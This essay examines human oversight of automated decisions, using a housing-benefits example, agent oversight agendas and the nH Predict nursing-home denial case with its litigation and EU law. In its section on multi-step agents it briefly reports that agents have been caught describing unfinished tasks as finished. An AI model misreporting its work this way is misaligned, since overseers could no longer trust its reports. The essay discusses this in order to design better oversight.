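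### Time, information, authority and protection

An official with 60 files in a six-hour shift has six minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, she can read only 18. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding cases. An office that can't afford these conditions for every file would do better to review fewer files properly. It could have officials read every file in which the model recommends stopping payments and only a random sample of the rest.

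The official needs the original documents with their dates, and any evidence against the recommendation. It is less clear whether she needs the model's explanation or confidence score. The checklist recommends both, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the follow-up, people improved more, compared with working alone, when they received explanations. An explanation may also be useful as a list of claims to check. The checklist also recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need, such as Mr Costa's nationality, but the office must take care not to hide a disability that would make losing his home more harmful.

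A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for checking. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a decision-support tool were right 62.5 per cent of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and that their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy.

Authority means that the official can continue Mr Costa's payments without anyone else's approval. When Britain's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an outside advisory group that had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS checklist would also let reviewers pause the whole system if they suspect a general fault. One mistaken official could then hold up thousands of claims, so the office needs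 a manual procedure to fall back on and someone responsible for investigating the pause within a day or so.

Officials who have this authority may be afraid to use it, particularly because the model might turn out to have been right. The office can reduce this fear by judging an override on what the file showed at the time. It should also make agreeing with the model as much work as overriding it. If officials must write a page of reasons to continue Mr Costa's payments against the model's advice but can stop them with one click, a tired official will be tempted to click. Asking for the same short statement of reasons in both cases removes that temptation, though it makes the easy cases slower.

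### Who judges first

If an official reads the file and writes "continue, because the only evidence is a neighbour's remark" before she sees the recommendation, her reason can't have come from the model. The order matters because people seldom notice that advice has changed their moral verdicts, as Krügel and colleagues found.

Having a person and an AI judge a case separately can also improve accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which the answer stands if the two agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated it with more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and whether people would be rearrested. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

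The reason is that people who had already reached the wrong answer adopted correct advice only 34 per cent of the time. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right. Tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. An office that fears one kind of AI error much more than the others should check how often tie-breakers would accept that error.

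The procedure has another advantage that Berger and colleagues don't measure. Whatever the outcome, at least one person has reached it without seeing the machine's answer and can give the claimant her own reasons. But the procedure requires a second reviewer in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The tie-breakers in the simulation didn't know they were settling a disagreement, whereas a real one probably would, and might guess which answer was the machine's.

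A randomised trial with 70 doctors gives a reason not to apply the rule everywhere. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had some doctors consult a customised GPT-4 before diagnosing a case and others only after giving their own answer. Doctors without AI scored 75 per cent, those who consulted it first scored 85, and those who answered first scored 82. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better than those who answered first. Answering first added about a minute per case, which was also not a significant difference.

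In the trial, the researchers told the AI to form its own view before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. The housing office should therefore give the model the file without the official's judgement, because telling the model to ignore it may not work.

Patients mostly want a correct diagnosis and care less about whether the doctor or the AI reaches it first. Even so, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the story made her own assessment first. Mr Costa, by contrast, is owed an official's reasons for stopping his payments, and a few minutes' delay does him no harm. The office therefore has good grounds to make officials reach their own judgment before consulting the AI when they are deciding whether to stop someone's payments,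 and to drop that requirement for reminders and other small matters.

### What to record

The office should record the official's first judgement and the fact she considered decisive, then the model's output and version, and then the final decision and the reasons for it. Without the first judgement, the record can't show how the model affected her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that simple measures of agreement don't distinguish people who follow a machine from people who would have given the same answer anyway. A better measure is the "switch fraction", which is how often people switch from their first answer to the machine's.

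Suppose two officials each agree with the model in 950 of 1,000 final decisions. The first official's initial judgement matched the model's in 940 cases, so she changed her mind in ten of the 60 disagreements. The second official's matched in only 700, so she changed her mind in 250 of 300 disagreements. The second official may be sensibly correcting her own mistakes, so the office has to check a sample of the disagreements to see who was right. Good results alone don't settle this because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes, people who accept everything from an accurate system will also get good results without distinguishing its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

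Full records take time, and officials who expect managers to rank them by their disagreements will write vague first judgements. Requiring them to choose a definite "stop" or "continue" helps, as does promising to use the records to fix the procedure and explain decisions to claimants, not to set individual targets.

### When to stop using the system

It is best to set the conditions for suspending a system before anybody depends on it, because managers with a backlog will find reasons to carry on. The housing office might suspend the model if any of these happened:

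- The officials' catch rate fell below the break-even point in two tests in a row.
- Appeals overturned more than one in 20 decisions to stop payments.
- The developer changed the model, until the office had repeated its tests.
- Officials reported the same fault in three files within a month.

The specific numbers are arbitrary. Suspending the system can also do harm, since claimants may wait longer for money they need. The office can limit this by keeping the manual procedure working. The EDPS checklist suggests occasionally testing reviewers without the system, which would also show whether they can still do the work unaided. It adds that a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

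### Signs that review has become a formality

An override rate near zero is the best-known sign of rubber-stamping. Hvizdalova thinks that people who approve 99 per cent of a machine's proposals are probably doing this. That depends on the machine, since officials should seldom overrule one that is nearly always right. But if the office knows that its model errs in 80 of 1,000 files, officials who override it ten times in those 1,000 files can have caught at most ten of the 80 errors. A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring. The officials in the earlier example overrode the model in about 5 per cent of files, but more than half of those overrides were mistakes.

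Speed is another sign, but averages can hide it. In an example from the ICO, a recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all, but he studies the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. His average time per candidate might look respectable even though he rubber-stamped every rejection. The ICO found that most employers believed such tools only supported their decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. The housing office should therefore measure separately how long officials spend on people who lose their payments, and whether the officials open the original documents.

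Bonuses for speed and targets for agreeing with the machine can make review a formality, even if every official is conscientious. An American insurer reportedly gave its staff targets of the second kind. Managers who set such targets can hardly blame reviewers for missing errors.

Reasons that repeat the model's wording are also suspicious, though an official may copy a sentence because it is accurate. A more reliable check is to plant deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones, count how many the officials catch, and intercept the rest before they affect any claimant. The office needs many planted cases to measure the catch rate. If officials caught six out of 20, the Wilson interval would run from 15 to 52 per cent, which is far too wide to show whether they were above the 35 per cent needed to break even. Even 60 out of 200 would give 24 to 37 per cent, which still includes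 35. The office can accumulate planted cases over several months, provided that neither the model nor the procedure changes.

### When the machine takes many steps

So far, the model has produced one recommendation for an official to review. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, so it isn't obvious when she should review its work. Suppose the housing office has an agent that requests documents, sets deadlines and sends reminders. It writes to Mr Costa at an old address, allows him seven days, records his silence as a refusal to cooperate, and drafts a notice to stop his payments. An official who reviews only the notice will find that he didn't reply, but could miss that the letter went to an old address.

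Reviewing every step would prevent this but remove most of the benefit of having an agent. Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that such systems act faster than people can intervene. Checking the monthly totals is easier but may reveal the fault only after many people have lost their payments.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. They build on the idea of meaningful human control, a standard under which a system responds to human reasons and its results trace back to a person who understood their role. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the housing office, it might contain:

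- Purposes: collect the evidence that an official needs to decide each claim fairly.
- Limits: the agent may write to claimants, but may not contact their relatives or change a payment.
- Considerations: illness, poor English or having no fixed address are reasons to allow more time.
- Triggers for handing over to a person: a letter comes back, a second deadline passes, or warnings start to fall mostly on one group.

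The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person in charge reads what it did, looks for patterns across many cases, and revises the agenda. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent manages the diary of a professor who leads a research group. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. The professor might realise only then that she cares more about those meetings than her instructions implied. To find such patterns, the housing office would have to read whole sequences of actions and compare them with its own records, because researchers have caught agents reporting unfinished tasks as finished.

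The account also determines who must explain a failure. If the agenda never mentioned people without a fixed address, or nobody read the logs, the person in charge must explain it. If the agent contacted Mr Costa's sister despite a clear prohibition, the developer must. The person in charge and the developer can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

Baum and colleagues go further. They hold that the person in charge is answerable even if her agenda was good, she inspected the results carefully, and nobody could have foreseen the harm. They call this strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that nobody can answer for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Following their co-author Maximilian Kiener, they reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Their view is plausible, since she can owe Mr Costa an explanation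 without being to blame, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that a person must always be to blame for a serious harm.

The greatest practical risk is what Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre, in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection reports that make no difference to what the agent does. They admit their proposal only makes this easier to detect. The housing office could check for it by removing the line about people with no fixed address, running the agent on old files, and seeing whether it gives those people less time. If they get the same amount of time, the line wasn't guiding the agent. Baum and colleagues think organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents they can't inspect and correct in this way.

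Their account is for one person supervising an agent, and they say it needs more work before it fits an institution. In the housing office, a manager may write the agenda while officials read the logs, so a fault can go unnoticed unless the named owner has to see both the agenda and the logs. Writing an agenda doesn't replace review at the point where serious harm becomes possible. The agent can gather evidence by itself, but an official should read the whole sequence, including the address on the first letter, before anyone stops Mr Costa's payments.

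## Tracing responsibility after a decision goes wrong

Bad decisions get past even careful review, and somebody then has to work out who answers for them. Inquiries tend to start with the person who signed off on the decision, and some end there, even though her employer or the company that built the machine may have left her very little to decide.

### Control that leads back to a person

Campaigners and diplomats who worried about autonomous weapons mostly agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over them, but not on what that meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

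- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that those reasons make relevant.
- Tracing: the system's results lead back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands (or is in a position to understand) what it can do, and also that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

They adapted both from Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, but in their version the process that responds to reasons can include machines as well as people.

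The intensive-care model failed the tracking condition because its paragraph relied on a note from four years earlier, while the committee cared how strong Mrs Adler was now. Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on what the hospital's staff knew. A clinician who signs without knowing that the model misreads old entries doesn't meet it, unless the hospital gave her the test results and she never read them. A manager who studied those results and bought the model anyway does meet it, even though she never saw either patient.

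It is hard to decide whose reasons a system should track. An insurer's software could respond perfectly to the insurer's wish to save money without taking account of a patient's pain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so responding to that wish wouldn't be enough, but people disagree about which moral reasons matter in a given case. An investigator can avoid some of this dispute by starting from what the organisation promised the people affected.

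### The person nearest to the failure

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and anyone who calls this operator error has to explain what the operators should have believed instead.

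A person in a crumple zone can also be at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator as possibly responsible. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also blamed her inattention, but criticised Uber's safety management and supervision of drivers too.

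Imagining a more careful person in the same position helps to assign blame. An attentive driver would probably have braked in time, so the Uber driver deserved some blame, though not all of it. Careful operators at Three Mile Island might well have trusted the indicator light too.

### Owing reasons to someone in particular

In Coeckelbergh's terms, the "patient" of responsibility is the person to whom a decision-maker owes reasons. What counts as an explanation depends partly on who that person is. A regulator may want the system's error rate, but a woman whose insurer has stopped paying for her care wants to know why the insurer decided she was well enough to go home.

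An investigator can test whether an organisation had its own reason for a decision by trying to write a letter explaining it to the person affected. If nobody can finish the sentence "We stopped your payments because you..." from records made at the time, the organisation probably had no reason of its own.

### Six questions for an inquiry

Someone looking into a bad decision can work through these questions in order:

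1. What did the machine actually do?
2. Where was the fault: in a prediction, in a value choice built into the system, in the machine's moral advice, in how people applied its output, or in pressure from the organisation?
3. What did each party control, and what did it know or could it have found out?
4. Who owes an answer, and to whom?
5. Is somebody taking the blame for things she could not control?
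6. If nobody was at fault, what remains to be done?

Blame comes late in the list because an investigator who already has a suspect may describe the machine's role to fit that suspicion. Coeckelbergh notes that the parties involved may try to evade responsibility by misrepresenting what they contributed, so records made at the time are better evidence than later statements. He also wants investigators to establish who did what and when, since software may pass through several companies before it harms anyone.

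### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

In 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85 and lived in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home after badly breaking her left shoulder. She was allergic to pain medicine. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired a company called naviHealth to manage nursing home care. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

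The insurer stopped paying for the woman's treatment on the 17th day. According to her medical notes from that June, her pain was at the top of the scale and she couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. To continue her recovery, she had to use up her savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment, but the finding did not settle who was to blame.

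### What the program did

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. NaviHealth says that it does not use the program to make coverage decisions. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesman calls the predictions "estimates only". On this account, the program supplies facts and a doctor decides.

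Walter's records suggest that the program did more. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth's assessments of whether she qualified for coverage repeatedly referred to the prediction. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she had recovered enough to leave. The prediction therefore served at least as a recommendation. If nothing in her notes could have changed the outcome, the program in effect made the decision. Her notes contained about as much contrary evidence as anyone could expect, and the insurer still stopped paying on the predicted date. This is good evidence, but it comes from one patient, and the director may have had other grounds.

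A larger set of files would give a clearer answer. If payments for most of 1,000 patients ended within a day of the predicted date, although their doctors' notes showed very different recoveries, the program would be setting the end dates. If the end dates varied as much as the recoveries did, the program would probably be a guide, as the company says.

### Where the fault lay

Walter's slow recovery doesn't show that the prediction was faulty. Suppose ten similar patients needed 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 30 days. They average 16.6 days, but four of them needed longer, one almost twice as long. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that the neediest patients suffer when a company uses such a prediction to end care. NaviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether even its averages are right.

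The number also reflected value choices. The program was trained on how long past patients had stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who had exposed the same kind of mistake in the score that used medical costs as a measure of medical need, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The program then treats their early departure as normal.

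Ending payment at the average is another value choice, because it treats stopping too early as no worse than stopping too late. If stopping too early is four times as bad, then by the threshold formula given earlier, the insurer should stop only when there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the patient no longer needs care. Of the ten patients above, six would be ready by day 17 and eight by day 22, so an insurer that had to fix a date on admission should choose day 22. A doctor who read the notes on the day could do better than either date.

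nH Predict gave no moral advice, so any such fault lay with people. The clearest one is in how the medical director applied the estimate. A forecast based on other patients can't show that Walter had recovered when her own notes showed that she had not. Several former naviHealth employees also said that the trouble was how the company applied the program, not the program itself.

Ross and Herman also found evidence of organisational pressure, but it concerns targets from later years, which cannot explain a denial in 2019. According to internal documents, naviHealth's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1 per cent.

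The targets could greatly affect later patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If the program allots each of them 17 days, the total is 459 days. A 1 per cent margin is then less than five days for all 27 together, and a 3 per cent margin is about 14. One patient who needed three more weeks, as Walter did, would exceed either margin unless others left early. NaviHealth says that it based the target on company-wide data, used it as one of several measures, and did not apply it to the care of individual patients. But a case manager can reduce her total only if individual patients leave sooner.

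### Control and knowledge, party by party

NaviHealth has had several owners. A private equity firm owned it when Walter lost her coverage. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, did not buy it until 2020, so it is not responsible for her denial, whatever it did with the program afterwards.

The medical director could have recommended more days, and the facts against stopping were in Walter's notes. The director should also have known that a forecast was not enough, since a court had held in 1987 that nursing home patients on Medicare have a right to an individual assessment. An impossible caseload might shift some of the blame from the director to whoever assigned it, but no public record shows how many files the director had that week.

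Security Health Plan chose naviHealth and stopped the payments. It could have asked how often the program's estimates were too short, or required a doctor to examine patients who were still in severe pain. An insurer that contracts out this work still controls the terms, so it can't excuse itself by saying another company did the assessment.

The program's designers never met Walter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who design automated decisions rarely see how those decisions affect anyone, and that this distance can weaken their sense of responsibility. But the designers controlled what the report contained. A range, such as "Most such patients stay between 8 and 30 days", would have been harder to use as a cut-off than a target discharge date. NaviHealth had also pitched its service to insurers with an offer to share any savings, so it had reason to expect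 them to use the dates to save money.

What a developer should foresee also depends on how familiar the technology is. The encyclopedia cites Batya Friedman's example of a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. He may not have been negligent then, but a programmer today could not use surprise as an excuse. By 2023 naviHealth was in a position similar to that of today's programmer, because its supervisors were showing staff how many days appeals had added to patients' stays and how often the outside reviewers had sided with patients. The supervisors treated these figures as a reason to ask patients why they had appealed, but the figures were also a reason to ask whether the denials were wrong.

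### Who owed Walter an answer

Security Health Plan had sold Walter the plan and then stopped paying, so it owed her an explanation of why it thought a woman who couldn't dress herself could return to the flat where she lived alone. When Ross and Herman asked about the case, the insurer cited a health privacy law. That law is a reason not to discuss a patient with journalists, but it doesn't justify withholding an explanation from the patient. NaviHealth also owed Walter an explanation, because its medical director had asserted that she was well enough to go home.

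Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents people on Medicare, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the program's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. Even so, a patient who is told only "you should be ready by the 17th" doesn't know that the date was based on other patients' stays, so she can't point out how she differs from them.

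### Checking for a scapegoat

Nobody seems to have become a scapegoat for Walter's denial, but the case managers who worked under the later targets were more clearly at risk of becoming one. They collected patients' records, ran the program and met the families, but a doctor made the final decision. Amber Lynch, a case manager, said that relatives screamed at her and that most of her requests for longer stays failed. She said NaviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

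The case managers still had choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the freedom to act as a condition of responsibility, separate from causal influence and knowledge, and says that we tend not to blame people who were forced to act. A case manager who could lose her job for requesting extensions too often is under pressure, but she isn't forced to stop. If she stopped requesting extensions that she thought patients needed, she would deserve some blame, and the managers who set the target would deserve more.

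Doctors could become scapegoats too. UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every decision to deny coverage, based on Medicare's criteria. Whether that is true in practice affects how much the doctors are to blame, but the company bears some responsibility either way. If it is true, the doctors have to answer for denials that contradict the notes, and the company has to answer for how it supervised them. In 2021, for instance, a naviHealth supervisor told staff that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If the doctors merely approved what the program predicted, the people who arranged the work that way have to answer for it.

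### When nobody was at fault

Suppose instead that Walter's notes had shown her walking and dressing without help, that her own doctor had agreed she could go home, and that an undetectable fracture then put her back in bed. The insurer would have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This need not be a responsibility gap, because there isn't always somebody who ought to be responsible for a misfortune.

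The insurer would still owe her an explanation, and it should pay for the extra care, since it can bear the cost of bad luck much more easily than she can. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A medical director who shrugged at Walter's return to the nursing home would seem to lack a similar kind of regret.

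The insurer should also record the case and tell the developer. One undetected fracture is bad luck, but if 20 such records show the same kind of patient going home too early, the developer and the insurer can no longer say they had no way of knowing.

### How differences in reasoning affect responsibility

Machine reasoning differs from human judgement in ways that affect what each party controlled or could have known. The table shows who bears more responsibility in each case and what would change that.

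| What happened | Who has more to answer for | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict depended on the wording, and tests had shown this | Whoever knew and deployed the system anyway | They warned reviewers and had them check both wordings |
| The machine missed a relevant fact that was plain to the reviewer | The reviewer | She had no time to open the file, or risked her job by disagreeing |
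| The stated reasons hid the real basis of the verdict | The developer and deployer, because the reviewer knew less than she seemed to | She could see from the file that the verdict was wrong |
| The same flaw affected many cases | The developer and deployer | The cases were too few or too recent to show a pattern |
| Someone applied an average to one person as a rule | Whoever made the rule | The rule allowed exceptions, and the reviewer ignored them |
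| The reviewer saw the advice before forming a view | Whoever set the order of work | She could easily have read the file first |

More than one row can apply. The committee members have to answer for not opening the note about Mrs Adler's wheelchair. If later tests showed that the model had really chosen Mr Brandt because of his age, they would be less to blame for the age bias, since the paragraph gave no sign of it, but just as much to blame for the unopened note. If the model misread old notes in other hospitals too, the developer would have more to answer for, but this would not reduce the committee's responsibility.

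Several of Ross and Herman's cases suggest that nH Predict repeatedly predicted stays that were unrealistic given doctors' orders already in place. The program allotted 15 days to Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. A judge later ruled that her insurer should pay in full. For another patient, the program predicted a stay of 13.2 days, but the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. In both cases, the plan stopped paying despite the doctor's order. But journalists look for bad cases, so these can't show how common such predictions were.

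Successful appeals don't show how many denials were wrong either. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined refusals to admit patients to nursing homes, which is a different decision from ending a stay. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the figures for June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent, because nobody re-examined the other 820.

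Both extremes are unlikely, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Until it does, it has no good excuse for ignoring the warning from its high reversal rate.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Other patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists neither Walter nor Security Health Plan as a party, so the case will not decide who was to blame for her denial.

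Social media posts about the lawsuit often cite a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that this figure is the complaint's estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If so, the 90 per cent figure is based on about two denials in every 1,000.

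In *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, Clough (2025) reports that on 13 February 2025 a judge let the contract claims proceed but held that federal law displaced several of the others. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used an AI program instead. The legal question is close to the moral question of what role the machine really played, and the standard for judging it comes from the company's own promise. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to make coverage decisions, and the court has left that question for later.

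The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the program works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, how much it expected to save, and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. The company must also hand over performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who made recommendations about care, but it may keep back the source code and the data. Withholding these makes sense when the claim is that a program replaced doctors, since the code can't show how staff treated its output, but someone who suspected a faulty prediction would need the data.

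UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. The court required it to produce several categories of documents from 2017 onwards, because a change in the company's practices when it started using the program would be evidence of what the program did. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. However, UnitedHealth started using the program and naviHealth's managers at the same time, so the increase alone can't show which caused it.

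In the same dispute, UnitedHealth objected that naming everyone involved in ending coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. The more people contribute to a harm, the harder it is to establish what each is responsible for, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. If thousands of employees followed the same procedure, it makes sense to look first at the much smaller number who designed it.

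*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by doctors that their premiums were meant to pay for. On this theory, a member could lose money even if a doctor would have reached the same decision. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company raised it too late.

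No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

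## What the law requires and who is liable

The contract claims against UnitedHealth depend on what the company promised its members, but other legal duties apply regardless of any promise. The European Union limits the decisions that software may make alone, and from December 2026 its rules make developers pay for some of the harm that defective software causes. American states have narrower rules, such as those on firing workers and refusing medical treatment.

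### When does support count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

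An organisation might try to avoid the rule by letting software decide and having somebody else sign. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

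In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit scoring was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the score played "a determining role" in whether the customer got credit. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse credit in almost all cases. They also worried that customers would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't have the information.

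Under the ruling, national law can still authorise credit scores if it includes safeguards. The German court doubted that its country's law did so, because that law regulated how lenders use a score but not how an agency produces one.

A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on the factual finding about refusals. An organisation therefore has to know how often its staff follow the outputs that harm people, and an overall average can hide this. In the housing office example, officials overrode the model in 52 of 1,000 files. Suppose the model recommended stopping payments in 120 of the 1,000. If 40 of the 52 overrides were in those files, officials stopped payments in only 80 of the 120, and it would be hard to call the recommendation decisive. If only three of the overrides were in those files, officials stopped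 payments in 117 of the 120, and the office would look much like the banks in SCHUFA.

The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the housing office both runs the model and makes the decision, so Mr Costa at least knows whom to ask. A court would probably look instead at whether the officials played a real part in the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this. Four Uber drivers had challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic.

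The legal test can give a different answer from the moral one. Careful officials would agree with a good model most of the time, so a court that saw only the totals might conclude that the model had decided. Courts have good reason to look at totals, because they can count how often officials refused a recommendation but can't observe what an official was prepared to do. The office's best defence would be a record of what each official thought before she saw the recommendation.

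Article 22 is stricter about health data. A solely automated decision may rely on it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. If the triage committee merely signed what the model recommended, the hospital would probably need such consent or such a law, since the two patients' files contained little except health data.

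### Has Article 22 changed?

The EU had not amended Article 22 by late November 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposed change.

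The member states then agreed on a negotiating position, which they announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A law firm's summary, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), lists many changes in that position but none to Article 22. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, and negotiators could still restore the Commission's version. Until the EU passes an amendment, organisations have to follow the current text as the CJEU interpreted it.

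### What must the reviewer be able to do?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only support a human decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets essential public benefits, scoring people's credit, managing workers, and triaging emergency patients. The housing office's model would almost certainly count as high-risk. Software that only does preparatory work, such as putting a file's entries in date order, may be exempt if it doesn't profile people. This exemption gives developers a legal reason to prefer systems that only supply facts.

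Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. A reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly if the system makes recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
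- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people like Mr Costa that it uses such a system in decisions about them, even if an official makes the final decision.

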